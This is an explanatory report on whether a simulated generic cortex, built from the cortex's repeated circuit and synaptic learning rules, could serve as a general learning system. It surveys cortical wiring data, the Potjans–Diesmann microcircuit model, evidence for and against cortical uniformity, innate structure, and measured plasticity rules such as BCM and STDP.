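# Using the cortex's circuit and learning rules as a general learning system: what an efficient simulation would need and what it would show about AI

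## The idea and the background it needs

The cerebral cortex is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain. In people, it carries out much of the processing behind seeing, speaking and planning. Its nerve cells, or neurons, form a layered local circuit that repeats with variations across the whole sheet. The connections between neurons change with experience, according to rules that neuroscientists partly know. One might therefore build a learning machine by writing the circuit and its rules into a computer program and giving the program something to learn from. The program would start with no learned knowledge, so building it wouldn't require copying anyone's brain.

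A programmer could start by modelling the cortex under about one square millimetre of surface, a unit that neuroscientists call a cortical microcircuit. For scale, a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, the largest piece of mouse brain that anyone has densely mapped, holds about 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025). The programmer would set the connection strengths at random, within realistic limits, and feed in camera signals in roughly the code that the eye uses. At first the model's activity would bear no useful relation to the scene. But the learning rules would keep strengthening some connections and weakening others, and after enough experience particular neurons should come to respond to particular features, such as an edge at a certain angle. If the idea is right, a larger model of many joined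 patches would go on to learn objects, words and plans.

An infant's cortex may develop in much this way. Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, calls this the learning-from-scratch hypothesis. His *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2022) compares the newborn cortex to an artificial network with random settings, which is useless at first and gets more useful with data. The hypothesis allows the cortex's wiring plan to be as intricate as one likes, and the plan will make some patterns easier to learn than others, but the cortex still has to learn them.

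A cortex also needs goals to guide its learning. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises Byrnes's account, in which the brain consists of a learning subsystem and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which sets the goals, priorities and reward signals that shape the learning. A simulated cortex on its own would have only the learning subsystem, so its builders would have to supply the steering subsystem.

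### Neurons, networks and training

A neuron receives signals from other neurons on its branches, the dendrites. These signals raise or lower the voltage across the neuron's outer membrane. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a pulse of about a millisecond that travels along an output fibre, the axon. The axon ends at synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on the next, mostly by releasing a chemical. A spike makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire at an excitatory synapse and less likely at an inhibitory one. The size of this effect is the connection's strength, or weight. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (Byrnes, 2023) shares the conventional view that lasting memory is stored mainly in and around the synapses, though a few researchers place much more of it in the cell nucleus.

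Modellers often reduce all this to one equation per neuron. In the leaky integrate-and-fire model,

τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + RI,

V is the neuron's voltage, V₀ its resting value, I the current arriving through the synapses, R the resistance of the membrane, and τ the time over which the voltage leaks back to rest. When V reaches the threshold, the program records a spike, resets V, and sends each downstream neuron a pulse of current proportional to the weight of the connection.

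The units of an artificial neural network are even simpler. Each multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function f, so its output is y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …). The units usually have no spikes or voltage. The design builds on the work of Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who showed in 1943 that networks of simplified neurons could carry out logical operations. It has worked very well in engineering, but few people defend it as a description of the brain. The science historian Matthew Cobb calls McCulloch and Pitts's framework "complete rubbish" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025).

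To train such a network is to find good weights. The programmer defines a loss L, a single number that grows with the network's mistakes, and the computer then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w.

The derivative ∂L/∂w measures how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly, and η sets the size of the step. This procedure is called gradient descent. Backpropagation is the standard way to compute the derivatives for all the weights at once, by passing error signals backwards through the network from its output. Essentially every powerful neural network today, including large language models, learns this way. O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, therefore tests any theory of the cortex by whether the learning it describes approximates a general-purpose method this powerful.

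In an artificial network, an external algorithm changes the connections to reduce error, according to a University of Oxford account of research on brain learning. A biological synapse has no outside program to supply it with a derivative, so its learning rule can use only the signals that physically reach it. The problem of explaining how a rule with so little information could improve the behaviour of a whole brain is called credit assignment.

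This report measures computation in FLOPs. A FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number a computer performs each second. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, or 4,000 to 40,000 FLOP/s to run in real time, not including its thousands of synapses.

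### Three versions of the proposal

Talk of "running a brain on a computer" covers at least three projects, and they need very different things.

The best-known proposal for simulating a brain is to copy a particular person's. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes scanning one brain in fine detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. This approach needs the scan because the person's memories and skills lie in the details of their wiring. Such a scan is a long way off. The largest piece of human brain that researchers have imaged finely enough to see synapses is about one cubic millimetre, and by Zanichelli and colleagues' count, people have fully checked the tracing of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

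A generic cortex requires less information than a copy of a particular brain, because its builders need only know which kinds of neuron typically connect to which, how often, how strongly, and how those connections change. Researchers can gather these statistics from small samples taken from many animals, and a program can use them to generate a new network that doesn't copy any individual's brain. One of Sandberg and Bostrom's levels of success for brain emulation is close to this. A "species generic brain emulation" shows the full range of behaviour and learning capacity typical of the species, while an "individual brain emulation", one level higher, also keeps most of one brain's memories and skills. The generic cortex is a narrower target than their generic brain because it includes nothing beneath the cortex except what the builders find they need.

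One can also try to extract the brain's algorithm and leave out the biology. Byrnes compares what the source code would look like under each approach. A neuron-by-neuron copy would be an enormous list of numbered neurons, with the properties and connections of each. Code written by someone who understood the brain would look more like an unusually complicated machine-learning project, with legible learning algorithms and variables with names like "value function". Byrnes is interested in uploading people, so he would then load those algorithms with the contents of one person's brain, taken from a scan. Without that last step, the result would be a general learning system with no personal history.

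This version has attracted investment. Flourish, a start-up backed by Jeff Bezos, hopes to uncover the brain's "core algorithm" and build systems that learn continuously on a tiny fraction of current computing power, according to Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'*, which draws on WIRED's reporting. *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (Deutscher, 2026) covered the financing in June 2026.

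A generic cortex and an extracted algorithm differ by degree. A modeller can start with detailed neurons, remove the ion channels, then the branches, then the spikes, and check at each stage whether the model still learns. O'Reilly's program, Axon, is somewhere in the middle. It keeps spiking neurons and a learning rule meant to match the chemistry of real synapses, but he built it to learn tasks, not to reproduce a mapped piece of tissue.

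Copying a person is much more clearly distinct from the other two projects, and the distinction affects what counts as an error. A copy that learns slightly differently from the original has failed to some degree, even if it learns better, whereas a generic cortex doesn't have to match any particular person. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes a hybrid that behaves like a human for 30 seconds and then slowly diverges, because engineers have filled the gaps in its biology with working but non-human learning algorithms. That is a serious defect for the essay, which is about safety, but someone who wanted only a capable learner might not mind.

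The same essay predicts that partial emulations will arrive long before whole ones, so a working generic cortex would come before a copy of any particular person. It is less optimistic about modelling one microcolumn, a narrow vertical cluster of cortical neurons, and repeating it across the whole cortex. That can work only to the extent that the cortex is uniform.

### Simulation and emulation

The two words are often used as synonyms, but Sandberg and Bostrom gave them separate meanings. A simulation mimics a system's outward results. An emulation mimics the internal causes that produce those results. Their stricter version treats the original as a state x that changes step by step under inputs I and yields outputs O:

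x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t)).

A model simulates this system if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from a matching state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the system if its states also change by the same rule f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction but stress that it holds only at a chosen level of biophysical detail, and nobody proposes to match every atom. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which holds too little information to determine the writer's brain. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

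A model probably can't match a brain exactly. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny initial differences grow until the model diverges from the original. They suggest a looser standard, that the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise.

For a generic cortex, there is no single original to match, so only the definition's rule f still applies. The model emulates cortex to the extent that its neurons and synapses change state as real ones do. The state x includes synaptic strengths, so f must include the rules by which those strengths change, and a model that holds them fixed is an incomplete emulation.

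### Why learning is the crux

Most brain models hold synaptic weights fixed. Such a model can respond to input, sometimes very realistically, but it cannot form a lasting memory. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons describes a 2024 model of the fruit fly brain that uses the real wiring of about 140,000 neurons. Simulated sugar on its taste neurons sets off activity that matches recordings from live flies reasonably well, and the model reproduces feeding and grooming, but it does not learn. Schons counts changes in wiring due to activity among the components that any viable emulation must have, and finds no existing model with the full set. Zanichelli and colleagues also leave out long-term changes at synapses in both scenarios for which they estimate computing requirements, and they say the resulting emulations could not form new memories.

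Frozen weights hardly matter for some purposes. A researcher who wants to know how a fly's brain handles sugar needs the simulation to behave well for only a few seconds. But a general learner starts with random connections, so it is useless if its weights are frozen.

The learning rules are also harder to get right than the moment-to-moment electrical behaviour. An electrode can record a neuron's voltage in real time, but long-term changes unfold over hours or days through chains of molecular events that are difficult to observe in living tissue. A wiring map doesn't show how the connections formed, because mapping destroys the tissue and so captures them at only one moment.

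Even the right time window is uncertain. Animals that eat something and fall ill a few hours later come to avoid that food, but they don't if the nausea follows within seconds or minutes. An experimenter who assumed that only the last few seconds counted would struggle to make sense of this. Byrnes cites work by Adaikkan and Rosenblum that traces the effect to two molecular processes in one region of the cortex. Both begin 15 to 30 minutes after a new taste, and one winds down after three hours and the other after eight.

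Small errors in a learning rule can accumulate. If a faulty rule strengthens a synapse by an extra 0.01 per cent every hour and nothing corrects it, the synapse will be about 2.4 times too strong after a year and more than 6,000 times too strong after ten. Real errors would not all push in one direction, and a good model would include stabilising processes, but these have to be right as well. Without them, the simplest learning rules, which strengthen a synapse whenever the neurons on both sides are active together, can keep strengthening it without limit. A few minutes of plausible activity is therefore weak evidence that a model could learn for years, as a child does. The rules need not match biology in every detail, but they must keep working and preserve old knowledge while new knowledge comes in, which people manage and artificial networks often do badly.

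Simulating long periods is also slow. The largest human-scale model that Schons describes, from Fudan University, simulated about five minutes of biological time at 1/120th of natural speed. At that speed, one year of experience would take 120 years to simulate.

The case for a generic cortex depends on whether the circuit learns well with its own learning rules, and on how much computation it needs to run for as long as the learning takes. It also depends on what success or failure would show about AI, given that the cause might be the circuit, the rules, or the experience its builders provided.

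## The repeated cortical circuit and what it depends on

Anatomists divide the cortex into six layers, numbered from the surface down. Layer 1 holds few cell bodies, and modellers often treat layers 2 and 3 as one. About four in five neurons are excitatory. Most of these are pyramidal cells, which have short dendrites around the cell body and one long "apical" dendrite that reaches towards the surface. A pyramidal cell in layer 5 can therefore receive one set of signals near its body and a different set near the surface.

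### The route through the layers

Signals from the eyes, ears and skin reach the cortex through the thalamus, a cluster of relay stations in the middle of the brain. In the textbook account, they arrive mainly in layer 4, whose cells excite layer 2/3. Layer 2/3 excites layer 5, layer 5 excites layer 6, and layer 6 sends fibres back to layer 4, closing a loop. Layer 2/3 also sends signals out of the loop to other regions of cortex, layer 5 to structures that control movement, and layer 6 to the thalamus.

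The real circuit is less orderly. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (Granier, Wilmes and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence of strong direct connections from layer 4 to layer 5, and from some layer 5 cells back up to layers 2 and 3. Fibres from the thalamus can also drive layer 5 without going through layer 4.

Cells also receive much of their input from neighbours in their own layer. Becalick, Blot and colleagues measured this in mouse visual cortex in *Barcoded Rabies In Situ Connectomics for high-throughput reconstruction of neural circuits* (2026). They used modified rabies viruses, which spread from an infected neuron to the neurons that send it signals. Each virus carried a random genetic barcode, so finding the same barcode in two cells indicated a probable connection between them. They identified 7,814 connections to 385 neurons in one mouse. Layer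 2/3 cells received 42 per cent of their local excitatory inputs from other layer 2/3 cells, and layer 4 was the next largest source.

Such loops were already central to the "canonical microcircuit" that Rodney Douglas, Kevan Martin and David Whitteridge proposed in 1989 after recording from cat visual cortex. In their account, the thalamus supplies only a small share of the excitation, even in layer 4. Local excitatory loops amplify this weak signal, and inhibition keeps the excitation from growing unchecked.

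Cortical areas often connect in both directions. In monkeys, according to Granier and colleagues, forward connections start in layers 3 and 5, and feedback connections start in layers 2 and 6. Feedback arrives mainly in the upper and deep layers, and in layer 5 much of it lands on the apical dendrites. Many theorists think the two directions carry predictions and errors, but it is still unclear how a local circuit would compute the errors. The areas also don't form a strict hierarchy. One measurement that Granier and colleagues cite puts the mouse cortex at 19 on a scale where 0 means that forward and feedback connections are assigned at random and 100 means a perfect hierarchy.

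Inhibitory neurons make up the remaining fifth, and biologists sort them by marker genes. Parvalbumin (PV) cells form synapses on and around the bodies of nearby pyramidal cells, where they can prevent a spike directly. Somatostatin (SST) cells act on the far dendrites, so they can block an input before it reaches the cell body. Vasoactive intestinal peptide (VIP) cells mostly inhibit other inhibitory cells. When they silence SST cells, input to the dendrites gets through again, an effect called disinhibition. Lamp5 cells compete with SST cells to inhibit the dendrites.

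### The Potjans–Diesmann model as a specification

The most widely used set of numbers for building this circuit comes from *The cell-type specific connectivity of the local cortical network explains prominent features* (Potjans and Diesmann, 2011), which combined published measurements into a full-size model of the cortex under one square millimetre of surface. *Building on models* (Plesser, Davison and colleagues, 2025) reports that the program specifying the model takes fewer than 400 lines of Python and runs on a laptop. The model's size is deliberate, because a network of around 80,000 neurons includes more than 85 per cent of the synapses that its neurons would receive locally in a real brain, whereas a network of 10,000 includes only about 20 per cent.

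The program first creates eight populations, one excitatory (E) and one inhibitory (I) in each of layers 2/3, 4, 5 and 6, with 77,169 neurons in all. It then connects them at random, using a table of 64 probabilities. Each entry gives the chance that a neuron in the sending population has at least one synapse on a given neuron in the receiving population. INM-6's *Model description*, from the German institute that maintains the model, lists the values. In per cent, with senders across the top and receivers down the side, they are:

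| Receiver (neurons) | 2/3E | 2/3I | 4E | 4I | 5E | 5I | 6E | 6I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3E (20,683) | 10.1 | 16.9 | 4.4 | 8.2 | 3.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2/3I (5,834) | 13.5 | 13.7 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 7.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4E (21,915) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 4I (5,479) | 6.9 | 0.3 | 7.9 | 16.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 10.6 | 0 |
| 5E (4,850) | 10.0 | 6.2 | 5.1 | 0.6 | 8.3 | 37.3 | 2.0 | 0 |
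| 5I (1,065) | 5.5 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 6.0 | 31.6 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 6E (14,395) | 1.6 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 5.7 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 22.5 |
| 6I (2,948) | 3.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 6.6 | 14.4 |

To turn a probability C into a number of synapses K between populations of N₁ and N₂ neurons, the program computes

K = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − 1/(N₁N₂)),

which allows for pairs of neurons that share several synapses. The 4.4 per cent from 4E to 2/3E becomes about 20 million synapses, or nearly 1,000 on each receiving cell. The whole table yields about 299 million.

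Every neuron is the same leaky integrate-and-fire unit, with a resting voltage of −65 millivolts, a threshold of −50 millivolts and a time constant of 10 milliseconds. A typical excitatory spike raises the receiving neuron's voltage by 0.15 millivolts, so a neuron at rest needs about a hundred such spikes at once to fire. Inhibitory synapses are four times as strong. The rest of the brain is represented only by a steady current into each neuron, equivalent to input from 1,500 to 2,900 fibres, each firing eight times a second.

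This minimal model produces fairly realistic activity. Excitatory cells in layers 2/3 and 6 fire about once a second, and those in layer 5 fire about seven or eight times. Firing rates rank similarly across layers in recordings from awake animals, although layers 4 and 5 fire faster in the model than in rats. Potjans and Diesmann also simulated a 10-millisecond burst of extra spikes from the thalamus. Layers 4 and 6 responded first. Layers 2/3 and 5 then became active at about the same time, which is earlier for layer 5 than the textbook sequence predicts. A second wave of activity followed in layer 5 as input arrived from layer 2/3.

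The response stopped quickly because of an imbalance in the table. An excitatory cell in layer 2/3 is about nine times as likely to connect to a given inhibitory cell in layer 4 as to a given excitatory one (6.9 against 0.8 per cent). Activity in layer 2/3 therefore shuts down layer 4, which caused it. When Potjans and Diesmann removed this preference and three weaker ones like it, firing rates rose steeply. They could bring the rates back down by adjusting other strengths, but a brief input then set off activity that passed back and forth between the layers long after the input had ended. The circuit's stability depends on a few entries in the table that a modeller could easily get wrong.

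The model has only one kind of inhibitory cell per layer, so it cannot reproduce the different roles of PV, SST and VIP cells. *A layered microcircuit model of somatosensory cortex with three interneuron types* includes all three. Both models use point neurons, which have no dendrites, so feedback to the top of a layer 5 cell has the same effect as input at its base. Potjans and Diesmann filled gaps in the data by combining measurements from several areas and from cats and rats, so their table may not describe any actual piece of cortex. Plesser and colleagues add that the model has too little slow activity and performs no particular function. They say the lack of function is deliberate, because the model describes the circuit's resting state and its response to disturbance.

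For a learning system, the model's most serious omission is that its synapses never change. Realistic activity also doesn't show that the synapses store anything useful. Engineers can now run the model twenty times faster than real time, and they check each new version against standard statistics of its spiking. According to Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, replacing all the individual weights in a connection with their average doesn't change the standard measure of correlation between neurons. A network could therefore pass that check even after losing everything it had learned.

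### Whether one circuit serves every function

The neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle gave the classic statement of the uniformity hypothesis in *An Organizing Principle for Cerebral Function* (1978). He proposed that every part of the neocortex, the six-layered sheet that makes up nearly all of the human cortex, performs the same basic operation. A patch becomes visual, auditory or motor because of what it connects to. If he was right, builders of a generic cortex need to get only one circuit working and can then copy it.

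Anatomy gives the idea some support. Plesser and colleagues note that brain volume grew about a thousandfold from mouse to human while the circuit under a square millimetre of cortex stayed largely the same, and that this circuit is similar across areas that handle sight, sound, touch and the planning of movement. But similar circuits could still do different jobs. A more direct test is to give a patch of cortex input it doesn't normally receive and see how it develops.

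In *Induction of Visual Orientation Modules in Auditory Cortex* (2000), Sharma, Angelucci and Sur redirected visual input to the auditory cortex of ferrets, which are born so immature that the fibres from the eye are still growing. Surgeons cut off the normal input to the auditory part of the thalamus, and fibres from the eye grew into it instead. The auditory thalamus kept its usual connections to the auditory cortex, which therefore received visual signals as it developed. In the adult animals, neurons there responded to edges at particular angles about as selectively as neurons in normal visual cortex. Neurons with similar preferences sat together, as in visual cortex, but the overall map was less orderly, and the sideways connections within the area had only partly shifted towards the visual pattern.

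In a companion paper, von Melchner, Pallas and Sur tested whether the animals could use these signals. They rewired one hemisphere and taught ferrets to respond one way to lights and another to sounds. When a light appeared where only the rewired pathway could detect it, the ferrets treated it as a light. They could also tell coarse stripes apart, though less sharply than with normal vision.

Evidence from blind people points in a similar direction. Sadato and colleagues found in 1996 that reading Braille activates the primary visual cortex of people who lost their sight early. Activity alone doesn't show that the area contributes to reading, so in 1997 Cohen and colleagues disrupted it with magnetic pulses while volunteers identified letters by touch. The pulses caused blind readers to make more errors but didn't affect how well sighted volunteers read raised letters. Bedny and colleagues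 reported in 2011 that parts of the visual cortex in people born blind respond to language, which is a much larger change of role than from sight to touch.

Tamar Makin and John Krakauer dispute the usual reading of such results in *Against Cortical Reorganisation* (2023). They argue that these areas already have weak inputs from other senses, and that losing a sense strengthens existing abilities without giving an area a new function. If they are right, the blind cases are weaker evidence for a universal circuit. The ferret result is limited because primary visual and primary auditory cortex are among the most similar pairs of cortical areas. It shows that input can shape a circuit that processes sensation, but not that the same circuit could perform a task such as planning a journey.

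Cortical areas also differ in clear ways. Some human areas have a very thin layer 4 with few neurons, so models of the whole cortex can't copy the Potjans–Diesmann model everywhere. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* represents each area in one hemisphere with its own layered square millimetre. According to Plesser and colleagues, it keeps the relative connection probabilities from the Potjans–Diesmann model and lets the numbers of synapses vary with the numbers of neurons. Granier and colleagues point out that gene activity also varies greatly between areas in excitatory cells, but not in inhibitory cells.

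The circuit also differs between species in more than size. In *Connectomic Comparison of Mouse and Human Cortex* (2022), Loomba and colleagues used electron microscopy to compare mouse, monkey and human samples. Inhibitory neurons were about 2.5 times as common in the human samples as in the mouse samples, yet pyramidal cells did not receive a correspondingly larger share of inhibition. The extra cells mostly enlarged the network of connections between inhibitory neurons, a difference that a table based on rodents and cats would miss.

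### What the mouse wiring map adds

The most detailed evidence on wiring comes from the MICrONS project, whose main results are reported in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025). The team recorded the activity of about 76,000 excitatory neurons while a mouse watched films. They then cut the same cubic millimetre of its brain into nearly 28,000 slices and traced the wiring in electron microscope images. The volume spans four visual areas. Excitatory neurons that responded to similar things tended to be connected, both within and between areas.

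The inhibitory wiring was more selective than many researchers had assumed. Schneider-Mizell, Bodor and colleagues (2024) studied a column that ran through all the layers and classified its inhibitory cells by where they placed their synapses (*Cell-type-specific inhibitory circuitry from a connectomic census of mouse visual cortex*). These cells connect to particular types of excitatory neuron, and inhibitory cells from very different groups can share the same targets (The Transmitter, *Inhibitory cells work in concert to orchestrate neuronal activity in mouse brain*). Reimann, Egas Santander and colleagues (2024) analysed the same volume and found large groups of excitatory neurons wired in non-random patterns, along with inhibition of specific targets (*Specific inhibition and disinhibition in the higher-order structure of a cortical connectome*).

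This counts against the Potjans–Diesmann model's assumption that wiring within a population is random. It is weaker evidence against uniformity across the cortex. A connection table for a hundred cell types has 10,000 entries, compared with 64 for eight populations, but the larger table could still repeat across the cortex. Granier and colleagues propose a framework like this, in which a few blueprints of connections between cell types generate the network. MICrONS covers only visual areas in one mouse, so it can't show whether the same rules hold in other areas, such as frontal cortex.

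Some of the specific wiring may also result from learning. Znamenskiy, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Functional specificity of recurrent inhibition in visual cortex*, found that PV cells most strongly inhibit the pyramidal cells that strongly excite them and respond to the same visual features. A blueprint based only on cell type could not specify these matches, because the cells can belong to the same two types and differ only in what they respond to. A generic cortex would have to develop the matches through its learning rules or through spontaneous activity before any experience, so checking for them would be a useful test of whether the rules work.

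The evidence favours a common circuit template that varies between areas over a single identical circuit. A builder could use the same program for every area but would need to give each area its own cell numbers and connection probabilities. Nobody has yet shown that a template adjusted this way can learn every function the cortex performs.

### What the cortex does not supply

Even a perfect sheet of cortex would not behave like an animal on its own. It needs a thalamus, which does more than relay sensory signals to the cortex. The cortex sends many fibres back to the thalamus, and parts of the thalamus take their main input from one cortical area and pass signals on to another. The cortex and thalamus therefore work as a loop, which is central to O'Reilly's theory of learning by prediction.

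It also needs a way to choose what to do. Much of this work falls to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Their output cells continuously inhibit the thalamus and the movement centres in the brainstem. Signals from the cortex can interrupt this inhibition for one action while leaving it in place for others, so that the animal doesn't try to turn left and right at once. Synapses here change under the influence of dopamine, a chemical that midbrain neurons release. In a standard account, which Schultz, Dayan and Montague set out in 1997, dopamine reports the difference between the reward that an animal expected and how things turned out:

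δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is the future reward the animal expected in its previous situation, V(s′) is what it expects now, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. A positive δ makes the preceding action more likely in future. The cortex can help predict V, but r has to come from somewhere else.

Rapid memory for events depends on the hippocampus, a curled structure at the inner edge of the cortex. In 1953 a surgeon removed most of it from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Molaison kept many older memories and could still learn new motor skills, but he could no longer remember new events for more than a short time. In 1995 McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly explained why a brain might need a fast learning system alongside a slow one. A network that stores overlapping knowledge in shared weights has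 to change slowly, or new learning will damage old knowledge. A separate fast store can record an event once and replay it to the slow network many times.

Hunger, thirst, pain and fear start largely in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which can sustain a lot of behaviour without the cortex. In 1994, Panksepp and colleagues found that rats whose cortex had been removed as newborns still played with one another as juveniles.

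Finally, a learner that acts needs a body, or at least a simulated one. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens so that one walked around a striped drum while the other rode in a gondola that the first one pulled. Both saw much the same things, but only the kittens that had walked later used sight to guide their paws normally. A recording of another animal's experience may therefore be a poor substitute for experience the learner causes by its own actions.

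### How much the genome builds in

The builders can start with a rough template and random weights if most abilities come from learning, but if evolution has already put the abilities into the wiring, they will have to find out what it put there. In *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, argues that most animal behaviour depends less on clever learning than on brain wiring that evolution has shaped. A colt walks within hours of birth, a squirrel can jump between trees within months, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. None of them has had time to learn so much from scratch.

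The genome is too small to specify that wiring connection by connection. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which can hold at most about a gigabyte. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than 1,000 synapses each, and identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits. A full list would take around 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, several hundred thousand times the genome's capacity. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and infers that genes must encode compact rules for building the circuit. The Potjans–Diesmann model shows how compact such rules can be. Listing the targets of its 300 million synapses would take about 600 megabytes, nearly as much as a whole genome can hold, but 64 probabilities and a few other settings are enough to generate a network of that kind.

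Biologists have begun to find the molecules behind such rules. Jézéquel, Condomitti and colleagues (2025) showed in *Cadherins orchestrate specific patterns of perisomatic inhibition onto distinct pyramidal cell populations* that two types of layer 5 pyramidal cell switch on different sets of genes, and that these genes help determine which inhibitory cells connect to each type.

Byrnes accepts that animals have many innate abilities but places them outside the cortex. In his account, the learning subsystem contains the cortex, the hippocampus, the cerebellum and most of the striatum, the main input structure of the basal ganglia. He estimates that about 96 per cent of the human brain by volume learns from scratch. Inborn reactions come from the steering subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. On this view, a newborn colt can walk because of circuits in its brainstem and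 spinal cord. The steering subsystem can also train the learning subsystem. For example, a simple inborn detector for looming shapes could trigger fear, and the cortex could then learn to recognise far subtler signs of danger.

Byrnes allows that the cortex's wiring plan can be intricate, and Zador doesn't deny that animals learn. They disagree about whether the newborn cortex already contains useful knowledge. Panksepp's rats give Byrnes some support, because complex inborn behaviour survived without a cortex. In Zador's favour, cortical areas form in predictable places with roughly the right long-range connections, and newborn animals of several species already have neurons tuned to edges. The tuning isn't decisive, though, because a cortex that learns from scratch could acquire it from the waves of spontaneous activity that sweep across the retina before the eyes open.

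The genomic bottleneck is encouraging for builders either way, because whatever evolution contributed to the cortex's starting state has to fit in under a gigabyte, along with the instructions for every other organ. But a growing embryo supplies the chemistry that turns genes into circuits, and a program would have to replace that chemistry or specify the resulting circuits directly. If Byrnes is right, connection statistics for each area might be enough to specify them. If much of the useful structure lies in finer patterns that evolution tuned, however, a network generated from those statistics would lack it and might learn far more slowly than an infant does.

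### The smallest complete system

The parts needed depend on what the system is meant to do. A sheet of cortex with a thalamic relay might be enough to learn to predict sensory input. A system that acts would need at least two connected areas, one for sensing and one for action, and all the connections within and between them would have to change through learning. It would also need a simple real or simulated body, an action selector that learns from reward, and a few fixed drives that determine what is rewarding.

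In a small robot built this way, a camera would feed the sensory area through the relay, the action area would propose movements, and the selector would let one of them reach the wheels. A low battery would serve as hunger and a collision as pain. The robot could manage without a hippocampus if it only had to learn from things that happened often, but it would need a fast memory like the hippocampus to remember where it had seen a charger once, the day before.

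Only the cortex in this system has to be biologically realistic. The builders could use a standard reinforcement-learning program as the selector, a database as the fast memory and a few lines of code for each drive. These substitutes would save a lot of work, but they could also do much of the learning themselves. To find out how much the cortex contributed, the builders would have to freeze its weights, or replace it with an ordinary network of similar size, and train the robot again.

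## How synapses change in real cortex

A simulated cortex that learns needs a rule for changing its synapses, and neuroscientists have measured several. Most of the measurements come from thin slices of rodent brain kept alive in a dish. An experimenter stimulates some incoming axons with a test pulse and records the small voltage rise in a receiving neuron. The experimenter then applies a conditioning pattern, such as a burst of rapid stimulation. If the same test pulse still causes a larger response than before half an hour later, the synapses have undergone long-term potentiation, or LTP. A lasting decrease in the response is called long-term depression, or LTD.

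Many of these slices come from the hippocampus rather than the cortex, because hippocampal axons run in a neat bundle from one group of cells, CA3, to another, CA1. In the formulas below, w is the strength of a connection, x the activity of the sending neuron and y the activity of the receiving neuron.

### Firing rates and spike timing

Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that a connection strengthens when the sending neuron repeatedly helps to make the receiving neuron fire. The simplest version is

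Δw = η x y.

Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo found supporting evidence in 1973, when rapid stimulation of axons entering the rabbit hippocampus strengthened the synapses for hours. For more than 20 years afterwards, according to *Non-Hebbian spike-timing-dependent plasticity in cerebellar circuits*, researchers did not separate the effect of the input from that of the receiving neuron's own spikes.

Left to itself, Hebb's formula strengthens synapses without limit. In 1982 Elie Bienenstock, Leon Cooper and Paul Munro proposed a remedy, now called the BCM rule:

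Δw = η x y (y − θ).

An active synapse weakens when the receiving neuron fires below a threshold rate θ and strengthens when it fires above θ. The threshold rises with the neuron's recent average of the square of its firing rate. If θ is 10 spikes a second, a synapse active while the neuron fires at 20 gets stronger. But if the neuron keeps firing at 20, θ climbs above 20 and the same activity weakens the synapse.

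Experiments support both parts of the rule. In 1992 Serena Dudek and Mark Bear gave hippocampal synapses 900 pulses at various rates. One to three pulses a second weakened them, ten had little effect, and fifty strengthened them. Bear's group later found that in the visual cortex of rats raised in the dark, synapses switched from weakening to strengthening at lower rates, as a sliding threshold predicts. However, Friedemann Zenke, Wulfram Gerstner and Surya Ganguli pointed out in 2017 that simulated networks stay stable only if the stabilising process acts within seconds or minutes, while most of those biologists have measured take hours or days.

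Rates ignore the order in which two neurons fire. In 1998 Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo paired single spikes in cultured rat hippocampal neurons, 60 times at one pair a second. Synapses strengthened when the sending neuron fired just before the receiving one and weakened when it fired just after. This is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, or STDP. With Δt as the time from the sending spike to the receiving spike, modellers write it as

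Δw = A₊ exp(−Δt/τ₊) when Δt > 0, and Δw = −A₋ exp(Δt/τ₋) when Δt < 0.

*Synchronization and Inter-Layer Interactions of Noise-Driven Neural Networks* gives typical values of 17 milliseconds for τ₊ and 34 milliseconds for τ₋. At those values, a spike that leads by 10 milliseconds produces 56 per cent of the maximum strengthening, and one that leads by 50 milliseconds produces 5 per cent. Modellers have favoured the rule because it is local and easy to program.

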